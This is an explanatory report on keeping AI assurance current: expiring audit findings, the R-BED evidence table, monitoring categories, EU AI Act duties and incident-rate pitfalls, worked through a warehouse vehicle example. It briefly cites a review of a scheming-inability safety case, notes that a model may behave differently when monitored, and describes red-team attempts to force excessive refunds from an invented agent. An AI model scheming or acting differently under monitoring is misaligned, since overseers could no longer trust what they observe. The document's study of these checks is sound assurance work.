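An audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to be tied to the conditions it assumes, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, and releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would detect configuration changes and downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the changes.

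*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives another reason for an expiry date. When a safety case rests on a model's inability to do something, the developer may be working hard to give the next model that ability. The reviewers recommend that a safety case justify how long it is valid and explain what behaviour would invalidate it.

The warehouse supplier could state that its finding holds for weights with a certain hash, certain standing instructions, orders from trained staff, and floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.5. Attestation can check the first two every morning if the vehicle's computer measures both files. A person has to check the other two by noting who types the orders and measuring the floor's friction. If the certificate lapses automatically only when a hash changes, it will still look valid in December, when temporary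 staff type the orders and the vehicles brake on a wet floor.

The hardest part is deciding which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. If every change requires retesting, a supplier has to repeat 3,000 trips after correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions, and may put off useful repairs to avoid repeating them. If too few changes do, the supplier can describe the cheaper model as a minor update.

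### R-BED's route from evidence to decision

*R-BED*, the November 2026 framework for evaluating whole systems, proposes a way to decide. The people keeping the records list the components that each piece of evidence depends on, and how critical each one is. When a component changes, they look up the consequence:

| The evidence depends on the component | Tiny change | Minor change | Major change |
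|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone repeats the test. Replacing the warehouse model would invalidate the 3,000 trips but not the braking tests on the real floor, because the model does not affect how fast a locked wheel slides.

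The method works only if someone knows the dependencies. To prevent the school bus fault this way, Waymo's engineers would have had to record before August 2025 that their tests of an old feature for clearing the way depended on how the software predicted traffic. An engineer who knew that might have prevented the fault without the table. *R-BED* also doesn't handle many tiny changes that add up to a large one.

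Each claim about a system gets one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The person in charge then chooses whether to deploy the system, restrict it, refer the decision upwards, fix the problem or stop. They can't choose full deployment while a claim connected with severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. If they restrict the system instead, the restriction must block the route to that harm. Running six vehicles instead of twelve would not do this, since any of the six could still hit someone.

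Failure and harm need separate evidence, because a safeguard may stop a failure from hurting anyone. For harm that results from a failure,

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

People often estimate the middle term by multiplying the safeguards' failure rates, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. They may not, since freezer mist, for example, might blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same moment. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, multiplying gives 2% for both failing together, but without evidence of independence the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

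The only worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. None of 25 attempts to force an excessive refund succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 13.7% on the failure rate. This was above the 10% limit fixed in advance, so the claim stayed unresolved. After the team added a separate check on the server, 60 more attempts without a failure lowered the bound to 6.0%. The agent was still approved only for a 30-day pilot on 5% of requests, because no evidence from realistic use showed that unauthorised refunds never happen.

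The example and the general guidance require different numbers of attempts. *R-BED* says 29 attempts without a failure satisfy a 10% limit, which is correct for a one-sided bound, but the example uses two-sided intervals, which require 36. Anyone adopting the framework should choose one rule before testing. Otherwise, a team with 30 attempts without a failure could choose the rule that lets it pass.

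Nobody has tested whether *R-BED* leads to better decisions. Its author states seven hypotheses and proposes seven studies, none of which has started, and the public software doesn't include the register that tracks changes. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) applied a different framework to a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, then interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own method. The distributor can sensibly borrow rules such as fixing the limit before the test, as long as it doesn't assume that a complete *R-BED* record makes the vehicles safe.

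### What monitoring can measure

Evaluators can reduce some doubts only once a system is in use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes doubts about an argument's logic, its evidence and conditions outside the developer's control. It suggests monitoring as one way to manage the last kind.

In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey draws on three workshops and 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories. The table adds questions from the warehouse to these categories.

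| Category | What the distributor might ask | A gap or obstacle that Rao and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Do the vehicles still give way? | Correct answers to compare against are often late, expensive or missing |
| Operations | Does the model answer in time when the network is busy? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Do staff still look before stepping out? | Too little research on how people and AI systems affect each other |
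| Security | Can an outsider send orders? | A model may behave differently when it is monitored |
| Compliance | Do the vehicles meet workplace safety rules? | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Are injuries rising across all customers? | Incident logs can miss harm spread thinly over many people |

Some problems affect all six categories. Monitoring methods have no trusted standards, organisations share little information about incidents, and each incident database uses its own criteria. Workshop participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation.

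Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. But counting comments can't show how common or serious a problem is.

The European Union's AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them. Organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor them, tell the provider about risks and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

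An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Whether the pallet vehicles count as high-risk depends partly on how EU product law treats the model's role in their safety.

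### Why an incident count is not a failure rate

Once a company collects incident reports, it is tempting to compare the totals. Suppose the distributor has two warehouses. Staff at the northern one report 12 near misses in a year, and staff at the southern one report 4. The southern one looks three times as safe. To find the failure rate, the safety manager needs two more numbers:

failure rate = reports ÷ (encounters × share of failures reported)

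An encounter here means a person coming within 3 metres of a moving vehicle. If the northern warehouse had 60,000 encounters and staff reported 80% of near misses, its near-miss rate is 25 per 100,000 encounters. If the southern warehouse had 8,000 encounters and staff reported half, its rate is 100 per 100,000, four times as high. Even this comparison fails if one site counts every sudden stop as a near miss and the other counts only contact.

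*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes all three problems in American data on driverless cars. For years, companies testing in California reported their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. These figures give a rate of disengagements per mile, but each company chose its own routes and conditions. The reports also left out testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation. California's regulator says the reports aren't meant for comparing companies, and it has since changed the rules, which makes it difficult to compare years too.

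NHTSA requires reports of certain crashes. These can be incomplete or unverified at first, and several may describe the same crash. Companies also differ in how much they can find out about a crash, so a company whose cars send back more data may appear worse because it misses fewer events. The reports don't include miles driven, so they can't be used on their own to calculate crash rates.

The company that operates the cars usually has the best data on mileage and conditions, but it has an interest in the result. The paper's remedy is an "evaluation contract" that states in advance what ability the evaluators want to measure, what denominator they will use, which conditions count, how events get into the data, and who can inspect the data. The position paper calculates no rates, so it doesn't show how misleading the existing comparisons are.

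The distributor should have the vehicles log encounters from their first day, even if it has no plans yet to compare anything, because nobody can reconstruct unlogged encounters later.

### A model entry for the warehouse

An entry in a report should also name someone who can settle the question, and that is often not the evaluator. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that no single party sees everything. Developers' own teams have the deepest access to the system, while outside researchers and users may see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. For the warehouse, an entry might read:

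| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unknown | How often the model misreads shorthand orders from temporary staff and sends a vehicle into an aisle reserved for people on foot |
| Why the tests don't settle it | Trained staff wrote the orders for the 3,000 simulated trips, in whole sentences |
| Who could settle it | The supplier, using orders that the distributor collects |
| By what observation | The model reads 3,000 different shorthand orders at a desk, with no vehicle connected. Two members of staff mark the correct destinations beforehand. It passes if it sends no order to a foot aisle |
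| Restriction until then | The order system accepts orders only from permanent staff |
| What reopens it | New weights or standing instructions, renamed docks or aisles, or a new group of people writing orders. Otherwise, a review every 1 November |

The distributor could collect the orders from last December's messages to its forklift drivers, although people may word orders to a machine differently. If the orders are a fair sample, passing the test would show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong turns is below 0.1%. At 400 shorthand orders a day, that rate could still mean up to two wrong turns in a five-day week, on average. The safety manager has to decide before the test whether that is acceptable with the laser scanner as a backup.

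The restriction doesn't depend on the model, because the order system rejects the login before the order reaches the model. The restriction takes up permanent staff's time in the busiest month of the year, which gives the distributor a reason to get the test done. Someone at the warehouse also has to remember the entry when the docks get new names.

### Too many unknowns and too little data

A cautious supplier could write two hundred such entries, and the safety manager might never reach the one that matters. Hawkins and colleagues saw this problem in safety cases, where engineers added material "just in case" and weaknesses became easy to overlook. A supplier could also write too many entries on purpose, so that after an accident it could say it had warned everyone.

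The supplier can reduce this problem by sorting the list. Severity, and how much of the main conclusion would fail if the answer were bad, are better criteria than likelihood, which is often unknown. Entries that impose a restriction belong on the first page, and the rest can go in an appendix. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether several parts of an argument share the same weakness. Separate doubts about friction, mist and stopping distance may all exist because nobody has tested a vehicle near the freezer doors, and one visit could settle most of them. Sorting still relies on judgement, so customers need the full list in case the supplier has put something serious at the bottom.

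A second objection is that the supplier needs data that customers won't share. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data, and that a developer's privacy promises to business customers can prevent it from passing information on. The distributor may also want to keep its pallet volumes from a supplier that works for its competitors.

Many entries need less data than this suggests. The distributor could run the shorthand test on its own computer and send back only the number of orders and the number of errors. It could report near misses per 100,000 encounters without revealing how many encounters there were, but the supplier could not then calculate an error bar. Totals also hide detail, such as whether all the errors involved one dock, and in a small warehouse even a total for the night shift might identify a worker. If the distributor neither shares data nor runs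 the test itself, the question stays unresolved and the restriction stays in place.
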